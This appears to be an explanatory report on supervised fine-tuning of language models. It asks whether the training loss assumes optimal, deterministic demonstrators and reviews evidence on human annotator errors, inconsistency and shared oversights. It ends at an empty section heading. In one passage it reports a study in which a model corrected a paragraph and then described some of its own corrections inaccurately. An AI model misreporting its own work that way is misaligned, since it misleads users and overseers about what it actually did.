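# The assumption that human demonstrators are optimal and deterministic in supervised fine-tuning

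## How does a language model learn from demonstrations?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained language model to be more likely to give the answers in a set of examples. Each example pairs a prompt with an answer worth imitating, called a demonstration. The demonstrator is the person, or sometimes the model, that wrote the answer. Developers of chat assistants use SFT early on to turn a model that only continues text into one that answers questions.

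Training goes through a demonstration piece by piece and pushes the model towards producing exactly the piece the demonstrator chose. This seems to treat the demonstrator as optimal (always giving the best attainable answer) and deterministic (always giving the same answer to the same prompt). But real people make mistakes, differ in skill and often have several good answers to pick from. Does training really make that assumption, and how far do human demonstrations depart from it? How do these departures affect the quality and variety of a model's answers, and which methods deal with them best?

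### A language model as a policy

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of "learning", which can be one token or can split into "learn" and "-ing". The vocabulary of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, has about 128,000 tokens. Given the text so far, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. These probabilities are the next-token distribution. To produce an answer, a program draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that ends the answer. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

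$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", a term from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn from scores for its actions. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) apply this definition to language models in *RLHF Deciphered*. The situation is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the model is the policy. The model's choice of token fully determines the next situation, which is the same text plus that token. The whole answer can also be treated as a single action. Both readings are common, and the formula above links them.

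### One prompt, one written answer

Suppose a demonstrator answers the prompt "Suggest a snack for a long walk" with "Dried apricots", and that this makes three tokens: "Dried", "apricots" and the end marker. Before training, the model gives "Dried" a probability of 0.05 as the first token, "apricots" 0.20 after "Dried", and the end marker 0.50 after "Dried apricots".

The log loss of a token, also called cross-entropy loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. With natural logarithms, the three losses are 3.00, 1.61 and 0.69, which add up to 5.30. A token that the model had predicted with certainty would have a loss of zero. The model always receives the demonstrator's earlier tokens as input, so it computes the probability of "apricots" after "Dried" even though it would rarely have written "Dried" itself. Developers normally leave the prompt's tokens out of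 the loss so that the model learns to write answers rather than users' questions (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

Next comes the update. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's scores, and it is very simple: the model's probabilities minus the one-hot target, a target that puts 1 on the observed token and 0 on every other. Training moves the scores in the opposite direction. If only four tokens could open the answer, one step of size 1 on the scores would change the probabilities like this:

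| First token | Before | Target | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dried | 0.05 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Nuts | 0.40 | 0 | 0.33 |
| An (as in "An apple") | 0.30 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Cheese | 0.25 | 0 | 0.24 |

"Nuts" would have been a good answer too, but it loses more probability than the other two because the model had given it the highest probability. A real training step is much smaller. It also changes the network's weights, which all prompts share, so training on a question about snacks slightly shifts answers to other questions. The gradient is averaged over a batch of examples. For OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, Lambert gives a batch of 256 prompts and a peak learning rate (step size) thirty times smaller than in pretraining.

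One pass through all the examples is an epoch, and the number of epochs is chosen by trial. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI models that set the pattern for later chat assistants. They were trained for 16 epochs on human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that about 1.5 epochs worked best for a recent NVIDIA model. The datasets and measures differ too much to compare the two results directly. The InstructGPT models were already overfitting after one epoch, meaning that further training did not improve their predictions of held-out demonstrations, as measured by log loss. Yet people kept rating their answers higher with more epochs. Evidently, a model's answers can improve even when its predictions of its demonstrators do not.

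The loss is easier to understand as a probability. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes an SFT run in which the average loss per token fell from 1.286 to 0.307 in 313 steps. This means the typical probability the model assigned to a demonstrated token rose from about 28% to about 74%.

### Behaviour cloning, from vans to chatbots

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to learn from demonstrations. One of its methods, behaviour cloning, uses supervised learning to copy a demonstrator's actions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) notes that next-token prediction is behaviour cloning with the log loss, where the actions are tokens.

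Learning from demonstrations is decades older than chatbots. The best-known early example is ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau first trained it on 1,200 computer-drawn pictures of roads, each paired with the turn that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven metres ahead (*ALVINN*, 1988). At that point, learning from a human driver was only a plan. Pomerleau carried it out in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991). A person drove for about five minutes at roughly 4 miles per hour while the network trained, with the camera picture as input and the driver's current steering direction as the answer to reproduce.

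Pomerleau allowed for mistakes by the driver. The program stored 200 road scenes and discarded some at random in every cycle so that examples of bad steering would not accumulate. Instead of a one-hot target, it used values over 30 steering directions that peaked at the driver's own direction and fell off on either side, so a direction close to the driver's earned nearly full credit. A driver who keeps to the middle of the road gives no examples of how to get back there, so the program also made 14 sideways-shifted copies of every image and corrected the steering to match.

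The 1988 network also had trouble when there were two good answers. At a fork in the road, it could favour two very different directions at once, and its steering command then tended to swing between them.

The word "cloning" belongs to a parallel line of work on control tasks, much of it in flight simulators. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes an experiment in which three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times, producing about 90,000 recorded events. A program then derived autopilot rules from each pilot's logs separately, because the pilots flew differently. For example, a pilot can hold an altitude with the throttle or by constantly adjusting the elevators. The finished autopilot flew very smoothly, apparently because simplifying the rules had removed the pilots' slips and corrections.

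OpenAI extended the same method to general-purpose assistants with InstructGPT. It hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test and had them write the answers they thought a user would want. The first of three training steps was behaviour cloning on those answers. In the second, contractors ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings. In the third, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to get high scores from the reward model.

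### SFT among the other stages, and who writes the demonstrations now

Before SFT, the model learns in pretraining to predict the next token of text, using the same log loss as SFT. Llama 3 was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens. The pretrained model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. Asked for the capital of France, it may continue with more quiz questions, because such text often does. SFT teaches it the form of an answer. Preference training follows, either with a reward model, as in InstructGPT, or directly on pairs of better and worse answers. More recent recipes add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the outcome, such as whether a sum is right or code passes its tests.

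SFT is closely related to reinforcement learning. In the common policy-gradient form of reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training pushes each token's probability up or down in proportion to its "advantage", an estimate of how much better the token was than the model's average choice. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out that SFT is the special case where the answers come from a fixed dataset and every demonstrated token has an advantage of 1.

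The order of the stages is no longer fixed either. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, went through SFT, reinforcement learning, SFT again and then more reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, several 2026 models were each taught by a group of specialist models, which had been trained further after a shared round of SFT.

The demonstrators have changed even more. Lambert writes that soon after ChatGPT appeared, human-written datasets of about 10,000 examples were the state of the art, but that large synthetic datasets now work best on most tasks. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million examples, most of them from other models. DeepSeek-R1 used about 800,000 examples in its second round of SFT, largely filtered answers from its own earlier checkpoint. Reports from the second half of 2026 describe the same practice. *Motif 3* (2026) draws mainly on NVIDIA's Nemotron datasets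 and adds collected and synthetic material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers the SFT of a teacher model for alignment. Many of the answers come from the lab's own older checkpoints, while the synthetic conversations begin with questions from real users. The Beam team also removed examples in which the model guessed instead of admitting that it did not know, so model demonstrators need checking too.

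People still write some of the demonstrations. In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues described the typical demonstrator as a human expert. The developers of the leading closed models do not publish their full training methods, so outsiders do not know how many human-written answers they use.

### Reward, entropy, temperature and divergence

A reward is a number that measures how good an answer is. Suppose a prompt asks for a snack for a long walk, and nuts and apricots each get a reward of 1 while ice cream gets 0. A policy that suggests nuts 60% of the time, apricots 30% and ice cream 10% then averages 0.9. An optimal demonstrator averages 1, the highest possible here, by suggesting nuts, apricots or any mixture of the two. A deterministic policy always gives the same answer to the same prompt, while a stochastic policy can give different ones. A deterministic policy isn't necessarily optimal,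 since one that always suggests ice cream averages 0. An optimal policy can also be stochastic, such as one that chooses between nuts and apricots by tossing a coin.

The entropy of a distribution, $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, measures how spread out it is. A deterministic policy has entropy 0, the coin toss has 0.69, and the 60/30/10 policy has 0.90.

Temperature is a setting used when drawing answers from a trained model. It divides the scores before softmax is applied, so a value of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged and lower values exaggerate the differences between them. At temperature 0.5, shares of 60, 30 and 10% become about 78, 20 and 2%. At 0.1, nuts come up 99.9% of the time. A stochastic policy can therefore behave almost deterministically without further training.

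The last two measures compare a target distribution $P$ with a model $Q$. Forward KL divergence averages over the target's samples, reverse KL divergence over the model's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_i Q_i \ln \frac{Q_i}{P_i}$$

Both are zero when the distributions match. Suppose demonstrators suggest nuts and apricots equally often, while the model says nuts 90% of the time and apricots 10%. The forward divergence is 0.51 and the reverse 0.37. If the model now drops apricots altogether, the forward divergence grows without limit and the reverse never exceeds 0.69. Ice cream turns this around. A model that gives nuts and apricots 45% each and ice cream 10% has a forward divergence of only 0.11, but its reverse divergence is infinite, because the demonstrators never suggest ice cream. (Usage varies: Zeng and colleagues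 apply the name "forward" to a divergence averaged over the policy's own samples.)

Minimising the log loss is equivalent to minimising the forward divergence from the data. Chaudhari and colleagues show this for pretraining, and the same algebra holds for demonstrations. For the model that outputs "nuts" 90% of the time, the average log loss on the demonstrators' answers is 1.20. Of this, 0.69 is the entropy of the demonstrators' choices and 0.51 is the forward divergence. Training can reduce only the forward divergence.

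## Does the training loss really assume an optimal, deterministic demonstrator?

The training loss assumes this only in part. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, state a strong form of the usual claim, which is that SFT tacitly treats each token in the data as "an ideal and uniquely correct target" because it trains towards a one-hot target. This conflates three claims. The first is that the demonstrator is optimal, so every answer earns the highest attainable reward. The second is that the demonstrator is deterministic and would answer the same prompt the same way every time. The third, which people rarely state, is that a single policy produced all the data.

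Each claim can fail while the others hold. Forty writers who each have one favourite perfect answer are all optimal and deterministic, but if their favourites differ, their combined dataset is not deterministic and none of them could have written it alone.

The log loss does not require the demonstrator to be optimal or deterministic. Developers introduce the assumption of determinism through how they collect and reuse answers, and the assumption of optimality through what they hope copying the demonstrator will achieve.

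### With unlimited data, the best fit is the demonstrator

Suppose the demonstrator gives answer $y$ to some prompt with probability $p(y)$, and the model gives it probability $\pi(y)$. The average log loss over the demonstrator's answers is

$$-\sum_y p(y)\ln \pi(y) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)}_{H(p)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)}$$

The right-hand side comes from adding and subtracting $\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)$. As in the snack example, training can reduce only the forward divergence, which is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the demonstrator's for every answer. So with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent $p$, the best fit is the demonstrator's distribution, including the errors. If a demonstrator gets 5% of sums wrong, the best-fitting model also gets 5% wrong, in the same ways.

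The optimum is deterministic only if the demonstrator is. Zeng and colleagues derive the same optimum and add that minimising the forward divergence is "mode covering", meaning that a model that can't match the demonstrator exactly tends to spread its probability over everything the demonstrator does, even if it then also produces answers the demonstrator never would. In that case, the loss favours too much variety.

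### One answer per prompt, repeated

Real datasets are finite. To analyse next-token prediction on such data, *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) groups the training data by context, meaning all the text before a token. In a large corpus, "She is excellent at her role as a" may come before "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother", each with its own frequency. The decomposition above still holds with these frequencies in place of $p$, so training pulls the model towards them. If a context occurs only once, the frequencies become a one-hot target. Its entropy is zero, so the loss on that context is all forward divergence, and training can push it arbitrarily close to zero.

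Thrampoulidis considers a dataset made up entirely of such contexts essentially improbable in practical language modelling. That is fair for pretraining, but such a dataset is close to the normal case in SFT, because the context includes the prompt. If every prompt is different and has one answer, no context within an answer appears twice. In *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) also consider the log loss's neglect of alternative answers more of a problem in SFT than in pretraining, which uses massive datasets.

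The gradient shows how this plays out during training. Let $z_k$ be the model's score for token $k$, so that softmax gives $\pi_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. If the observed token is $y$, then

$$L = -\ln \pi_y = -z_y + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \pi_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y]$$

The last term is the one-hot target, so this is the rule behind the snack table in the previous section. The gradient is zero only when the observed token has probability 1, which softmax never produces from finite scores, so the gradient shrinks but never reaches zero. Suppose two tokens start at 50% each and we run gradient descent on their scores with a learning rate of 1. The observed token reaches 90% after about 5 steps, 99% after about 50 and 99.9% after about 500.

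Li and colleagues make the same point with the sentence "I like coffee". Training on it lowers the probability of "tea", which is also a good ending, and has no natural stopping point before that probability reaches zero. *GIFT* (2026) instead derives the one-hot target as the zero-temperature limit of a softer target that keeps some of the pretrained model's probabilities.

However, a one-hot target doesn't make a model deterministic by itself. Suppose the demonstrator wrote a fresh answer every time the prompt came up. The average gradient would then be

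$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[\pi_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y]\big] = \pi_k - p_k$$

which vanishes when the model matches the demonstrator. Individual updates would still pull towards "coffee" one time and "tea" another, but they would balance at the right proportions. The balance fails when the same answer keeps coming back, because nothing then pulls the other way. One epoch over a large dataset is fairly close to the fresh-answer case. The model meets each answer once, and similar prompts with different answers do some of the work of repeats. Many epochs over a small dataset are close to the opposite extreme, where the model memorises one answer per prompt.

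Developers work at both ends of this range. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) list two epochs for Olmo 3 (on more than two million examples), two to three for DeepSeek-R1, and 15 for LIMO (on a curated set of reasoning problems). They also measured the effect of repetition, using worked solutions written by models. In one comparison, every Olmo3-7B run had a budget of 51,200 updates. After one epoch on 51,200 examples, the model's top prediction matched the demonstrated token 75.7% of the time. After 32 epochs on 1,600 examples, it matched every time. With more epochs, the training loss approached zero. On held-out demonstrations, the model's entropy fell while its log loss rose.

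By the standard of the decomposition, this model moved away from its demonstrators, yet its average score on three hard reasoning tests rose from 17% to 39%. Much of the gain may come from completing more answers, since only 24% of the one-epoch models' answers reached an end, compared with 89% after 32 epochs. More repetition did not always help. Qwen3-4B's score peaked at 29% after 8 epochs and fell to 12% after 128.

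Memorisation also makes a model more deterministic on text it has never seen. Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, trained several models for 20 epochs on 2,000 passages from a collection of fiction, until the training loss was almost zero. On held-out encyclopedia articles, news and fiction, the entropy of Llama 3.1 8B's predictions fell from 3.47 to 1.46, and the average probability of its top token rose from 48% to 74%. After the words "press coverage of Manchester", the original model gave "United" a probability of 42% and "City" 21%. The trained model gave them 93% and 2%, even though neither "Manchester" nor "United" appeared in the training passages.

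This doesn't mean the model learned that the people who wrote its training texts were deterministic. Training on the same passages in a different order led to noticeably different predictions, so which token ranks first depends partly on the order of the data. *Beyond Temperature* (2026) also found that hyperfitting does more than sharpen the old probabilities. Lowering the original model's temperature to about 0.59 gave it the same entropy as the hyperfitted one, but the share of distinct tokens in its texts stayed at 0.40, against 0.68 for the hyperfitted model. The ranking of the tokens must have changed too. When Llama always picked its top token, people judged its 256-token texts at least as good as the human-written originals 43% of the time after hyperfitting, up from 26% before.

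### Where optimality comes in

The log loss has no reward term. It handles correct and wrong answers the same way and weights every token equally, which amounts to a constant advantage of 1. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) concludes from this that SFT treats every token from the teacher as a gold standard. Zeng and colleagues also call the demonstrated response a "golden answer".

That is a good description of how SFT assigns credit, but giving every answer equal credit does not assume that every answer is the best one. With enough data, a weight of 1 on each answer trains the model to produce it as often as the demonstrator did. The demonstrator's optimality affects whether this imitation is worthwhile. If the demonstrator only gives answers with the highest attainable reward, an exact copy does too. Otherwise, the copy falls short of that reward by as much as the demonstrator does.

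Although the loss weights every token equally, tokens that the model finds unlikely get larger gradients. *SoFT* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the gradient on the observed token's score has size $1-\pi_y$, where $\pi_y$ is the probability the model gives that token. A correct token with a probability of 95% gets a gradient of size 0.05, while a typing error with a probability of 0.1% gets 0.999. The same rule lets SFT teach the model new facts, since those also start out with a low probability. Xie and colleagues note that a low probability may mean either that the label is doubtful or that the model lacks the knowledge SFT is supposed to supply. The log loss doesn't distinguish between these cases.

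An example with three answers puts all this together. Suppose every prompt in a large set has a very good answer A with reward 1, a decent answer B with reward 0.8 and a useless answer C with reward 0. The demonstrator chooses them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the training set contains one answer per prompt, drawn with those probabilities. Here are three policies a model might end up with:

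| Policy | Average reward | Entropy per prompt (nats) | Log loss on training answers | Log loss on new answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the demonstrator's distribution | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Always chooses A | 1 | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| Memorises the sampled answer to each prompt | 0.84 | 0 | 0 | infinite |

(The reward of 0.84 is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0. The infinite losses come from giving probability zero to an answer that the demonstrator does sometimes choose.)

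Copying the demonstrator's distribution scores best on new answers from the demonstrator, and memorising scores best on the training answers. Neither test favours the policy with the highest reward. This is true even when the losses are finite. A model that chooses A 98% of the time and B and C 1% each would get an average reward of 0.988, but its log loss would be 1.85, about twice that of the plain copy. If the log loss were a way of inferring the best answer from an optimal demonstrator, it would hardly penalise a model for outperforming that demonstrator.

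Copying and memorising earn the same average reward, but the memorising model always gives the useless answer on a tenth of the prompts, while the copy gives it a tenth of the time on every prompt. Asking the copy again therefore often helps. Someone who draws two answers and can recognise the better one gets an average reward of 0.96 from the copy, but still only 0.84 from the memorising model. Sampling the copy at a temperature near zero would turn it into the policy that always chooses A, but only because A is the demonstrator's most common answer.

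The loss ignores whether a demonstration is correct, and in one experiment this made little difference to test scores. Kopiczko and colleagues split worked solutions by Qwen3-8B into those with right and wrong final answers and trained Olmo3-7B on each set separately. After 16 epochs, the model trained on wrong solutions scored 40.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and the one trained on right solutions scored 37.3%. On the 2025 AIME, they scored 33.3% and 34.2%, respectively. The researchers suggest that the wrong solutions may have been useful because they came from harder problems. A solution with a wrong final answer can also contain many good steps, so this is weak evidence about answers that are bad throughout.

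### Demonstrators without names

Standard SFT also ignores who wrote each answer. If demonstrator $i$ writes a share $w_i$ of the answers to a prompt and draws them from the distribution $p_i$, the best fit with unlimited data is the mixture $\sum_i w_i p_i$. The shares depend on how much each person wrote, regardless of quality, so a careless writer with 900 answers counts nine times as much as a careful one with 100.

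The mixture is over whole answers. Because the model conditions on the tokens written so far, a perfect fit would continue each answer in the style of its opening words rather than drift into another person's style halfway through. But the pooled policy can still be stochastic when every contributor is deterministic, and it may match none of them.

If the prompt or a label shows who wrote an answer, the model can learn each writer's distribution separately with the same log loss. Most SFT data lacks such labels.

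Jing and colleagues studied data pooled from models acting as demonstrators, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-20B. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 36,000 examples, split equally between mathematics, code, science and general questions. Ordinary SFT raised the model's score on a set of science questions from 82.7% to 87.1% but lowered it on a mathematics set from 52.0% to 42.3%. Pooling clearly has costs, but the data mixed subjects as well as demonstrators, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop in the mathematics score came from treating the demonstrators as a single one.

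### Tokens with only one right answer

Defenders of the one-hot target can reply that many tokens have only one right value. Xie and colleagues accept that the target should be close to one-hot when the observed token is ideal and unique, but they propose softer targets for other cases. Where every competent demonstrator would write the same token, $p$ is one-hot, and it makes no difference how many answers the data contain.

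Such tokens seem to be common. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B solve AIME problems and measured the entropy of its predictions at more than a million tokens. The entropy was below 0.01 at about half of them and above 0.672, roughly that of a coin toss, at only a fifth. The low-entropy tokens were mostly word endings, pieces of code and parts of mathematical expressions, while the high-entropy ones were often words like "however", "suppose" and "because", which can change the direction of the argument. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) calls the low-entropy positions locks and the high-entropy ones forks. The position after "if n ==" in a program, for example, is a lock because the model has to produce one specific value.

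These measurements are of a model's own writing, and people may well vary more. Even at Qwen's rates, having one right token at most positions still allows many different answers. The entropy of a whole answer is the sum of the average entropies at its tokens. If a fifth of the tokens in a 500-token answer have at least 0.672 nats each, the total is at least 67 nats, the entropy of a uniform choice among about $10^{29}$ answers. Many of those answers would be paraphrases, and some would be wrong.

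It is also unsettled whether high entropy at a token means there are several good options or just that the model is uncertain. According to *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers disagree on this, and nearly all the work uses mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues have some evidence for several good options. Lowering the temperature only at high-entropy tokens hurt the model's AIME scores much more than lowering it only at the others. If the model had been unsure of a single right token, choosing its most likely token more often should usually have helped.

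Benchmark results don't show whether strict imitation is harmful overall. Xie and colleagues compared ordinary SFT with a version that scales each token's loss by the model's own probability for it, so that unlikely tokens count for less. They used reasoning datasets largely written or reformatted by models. On one mathematics dataset, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 32.9% with the weighted version and 16.7% with ordinary SFT. On medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B did better with ordinary SFT (47.4% to 38.6%). Xie and colleagues suggest that the medical demonstrations may have been closer to the desired answers. That can't fully explain the results, because Qwen2.5-7B did better with the weighted version on the same medical data (47.4% to 40.4%), and Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better with ordinary SFT on another mathematics dataset (40.6% to 32.2%).

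All of these runs trained the model on each demonstration only once (a single epoch), so the poor results of ordinary SFT are unlikely to come from memorising one answer per prompt. A more plausible cause is a mismatch between the way the demonstrators write and the way the model writes, which could worsen the results even if every demonstration were correct.

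## How noisy, inconsistent and suboptimal are human demonstrators?

Human demonstrators are rarely optimal and often inconsistent, but the severity depends on the type of fault. Careful second readers find few factual errors in short written answers, but when a model points out possible problems, people confirm serious ones in work that others had approved. Skill varies enormously among anonymous crowdworkers and much less among trained raters. Much of the apparent inconsistency comes from prompts that have several good answers.

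### Four kinds of departure

Suppose forty people answer the prompt "How long should I boil an egg in a village high in the Andes?" One of them types "70 minutes" instead of "7", which is a random slip. Most give the time that works at sea level, which is a shared error, because water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains and the egg needs longer. A few cooks who live at altitude know to add some minutes, which is a difference in skill. Even these cooks give different times depending on whether they like a runny or a firm yolk, which is legitimate variation, since both answers are good.

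A majority vote would remove the typing slip, but it would also choose the sea-level time over the mountain cooks' answer and discard one of the two good answers. Its accuracy depends on whether people make the same errors. If three people each get 80% of questions right and err independently, their majority is right 89.6% of the time, but only 80% if they all err on the same questions. On a question that 60% of people get wrong in the same way, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time, and larger votes do worse.

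| Departure | What helps | What makes it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | A second reader, several answers per prompt, a low sampling temperature | Many epochs on a single answer |
| Shared errors | A check that doesn't rely on the same people, such as a test, a source or a specialist | Voting |
| Differences in skill | Recording who wrote each answer, then selecting or weighting by person | Pooling answers without names |
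| Legitimate variation | Several answers per prompt, all kept | Voting, deleting disputed items, a low temperature |

The four are hard to tell apart when each prompt has only one answer, as is usual. If a demonstrator says to boil an egg for "nine minutes", that could be a mistake, an expert's correction or a preference for firm yolks.

### Written answers compared with a model's

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence on written demonstrations, though it is now several years old. The researchers hired freelance writers with good reviews to write near-ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. They then removed the writer's last reply from each conversation, had a model write 17 replies to the same prompt, and kept the one that a reward model ranked as the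 median. Crowdworkers preferred this reply to the writer's 56% of the time, or 51% when it came from a second model trained only to be helpful. Both models had been trained with reinforcement learning, so neither had learned only by imitating human writing.

Judges preferred the model's reply more than half the time, which suggests that the writers did not always give the best possible answer, but the judges were not very reliable. Crowdworkers on the project agreed with the researchers' choices only about 63% of the time. The comparison also used the median of 17 model replies, which excluded the model's worst ones, but did not filter the writers' replies in this way. Bai and colleagues add that many of the prompts were "softball questions" and that the conversations often seemed unrealistic. Their examples include flawed replies from both the writers and the model. A writer who was asked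 about fracking admitted to not knowing exactly how it works and then gave a statistic that the researchers call arguably misleading. In a proofreading task, another writer simply corrected the paragraph, while the model corrected it and then described some of its corrections inaccurately.

A year later, Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) described a similar check, a manual comparison of 180 human-written answers with samples from an SFT model. The samples were "often competitive" with the human answers, which surprised the team and led it to spend more of its annotation effort on preferences. The result is less surprising given that SFT trains a model to copy its demonstrators, since a good copy should do about as well as they do. The check therefore suggests that the copying worked, but it is weak evidence about how good the demonstrators were.

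In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked four language models to choose between human-written and model-written answers, and all four strongly preferred the model-written ones. No people voted on that comparison, and the researchers suspect that the judges simply liked the style of model writing. The human-written answers were still useful as references. When the best judge, Llama-3.1-70B, could see one, its agreement with people about which of two model answers was better rose from 66.2% to 67.9%. For all four judges, human-written references worked better than GPT-4 Turbo's.

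This evidence is dated, since today's models write far better than those of 2022 to 2024. There seems to be no public audit of human-written fine-tuning data from 2025 or 2026. *QUEST* (2026) includes an audit of SFT data, but the data consists of synthetic tasks for research agents. Human annotators, who could need more than an hour for a single example, approved 99% of the questions in one sample of 100 tasks and 98% of the tasks in another. The developers had already filtered out many weak examples automatically, so these figures describe a cleaned dataset and don't show that models make fewer mistakes than people.

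### Random slips

*ListQA* (2026) had 44 people write factual questions with answers for a test set, and a second person checked every pair. The team discarded 10% of the pairs because they needed too much rework, and corrected the rest. A training set without a second reader would have kept that 10%. About a tenth of the problems the checkers reported were factual, and the others were typing errors, vague phrasing and bad formatting. After the corrections, 8 questions (1.7%) still had errors, mostly because of ambiguous wording.

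Human demonstrators make many more errors on tasks that require precision. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports annotation errors in 42.5% of the 275 validation items of FOLIO, a human-annotated dataset that pairs English sentences with formulas in formal logic. Slight imprecision that would be acceptable in ordinary prose makes a formula wrong.

People also contradict themselves. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people on a graduate computing course judge pairs of model replies twice, once by choosing between the two replies directly and once by scoring each reply from 1 to 5, which the researchers converted into a preference. The same person's two verdicts on the same pair matched 60% of the time. In another 28% of cases, one of the verdicts was "no preference", and in the remaining 12% the person reversed their choice.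 Not all of this inconsistency is random, because the question format also changed, and Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats measure related but different things. Even so, people whose choices depend this much on how they are asked are not deterministic in any useful sense.

If people make mistakes independently, combining their judgements should remove some of the mistakes. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) tested this. Single labelers agreed with the researchers on 72% of comparisons between summaries, and the majority choice of three labelers agreed with them on 77%.

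Is that the gain to expect from independent errors? Suppose every comparison has one right answer and everyone errs independently at a fixed rate. Ouyang and colleagues report that researchers on that project agreed with each other 73% of the time. If each researcher is right with probability $q$, then

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.73,$$

which gives $q \approx 0.84$. For a labeler to agree with such a researcher 72% of the time, the labeler must be right about 82% of the time. A majority of three such labelers would be right 92% of the time and would agree with a researcher 78% of the time. That is very close to the measured 77%.

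Votes alone can't distinguish random slips from legitimate variation. The same calculation also works if there are no right answers and people with different tastes each choose the more popular summary 82 to 84% of the time.

### Errors that people share

A second human reviewer can miss mistakes that the first one missed. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to write critiques and ran it on ChatGPT training data that one person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they found that the critique had identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate test without critiques, a second person rated "flawless" answers that low only 6% of the time.

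The gap suggests that people tend to overlook the same flaws, but it exaggerates this tendency. The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, which were already more likely to be bad. The critic also sometimes reports problems that don't exist, and a confident critique can mislead a reviewer. Models probably wrote many of the answers, so the result measures how well people check answers and only indirectly how well they write them.

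In the same study, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed code containing bugs that other contractors had planted. They spent about 50 minutes on each review and still caught far fewer of the bugs than the critic did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge (of particular libraries, for example) and then to the difficulty of the bugs. Reviewers with the same gaps would miss the same bugs, so adding more such reviewers would help little.

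Other re-checks of human work have found similar oversights. *DeFacto* is a collection of summaries that people had checked for factual consistency with their source texts. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) used a model to propose further errors, which people then confirmed or rejected. They found inconsistencies in 128 of 500 summaries labelled "consistent". *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) reports a re-check of 100 human annotations about how research papers had collected their data. After quality assurance, 26% were still wrong, often because annotators had overlooked fine details. Neither study shows that several people would have made the same mistake on the same item, so they are better evidence of oversight in general than of shared error.

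Bai and colleagues give the clearest example of a shared error. Their crowdworkers often preferred replies containing broken web links, even though they had been instructed that lying isn't helpful and could have checked each link with one click. A majority vote among these workers would have favoured the replies with broken links.

### Differences in skill

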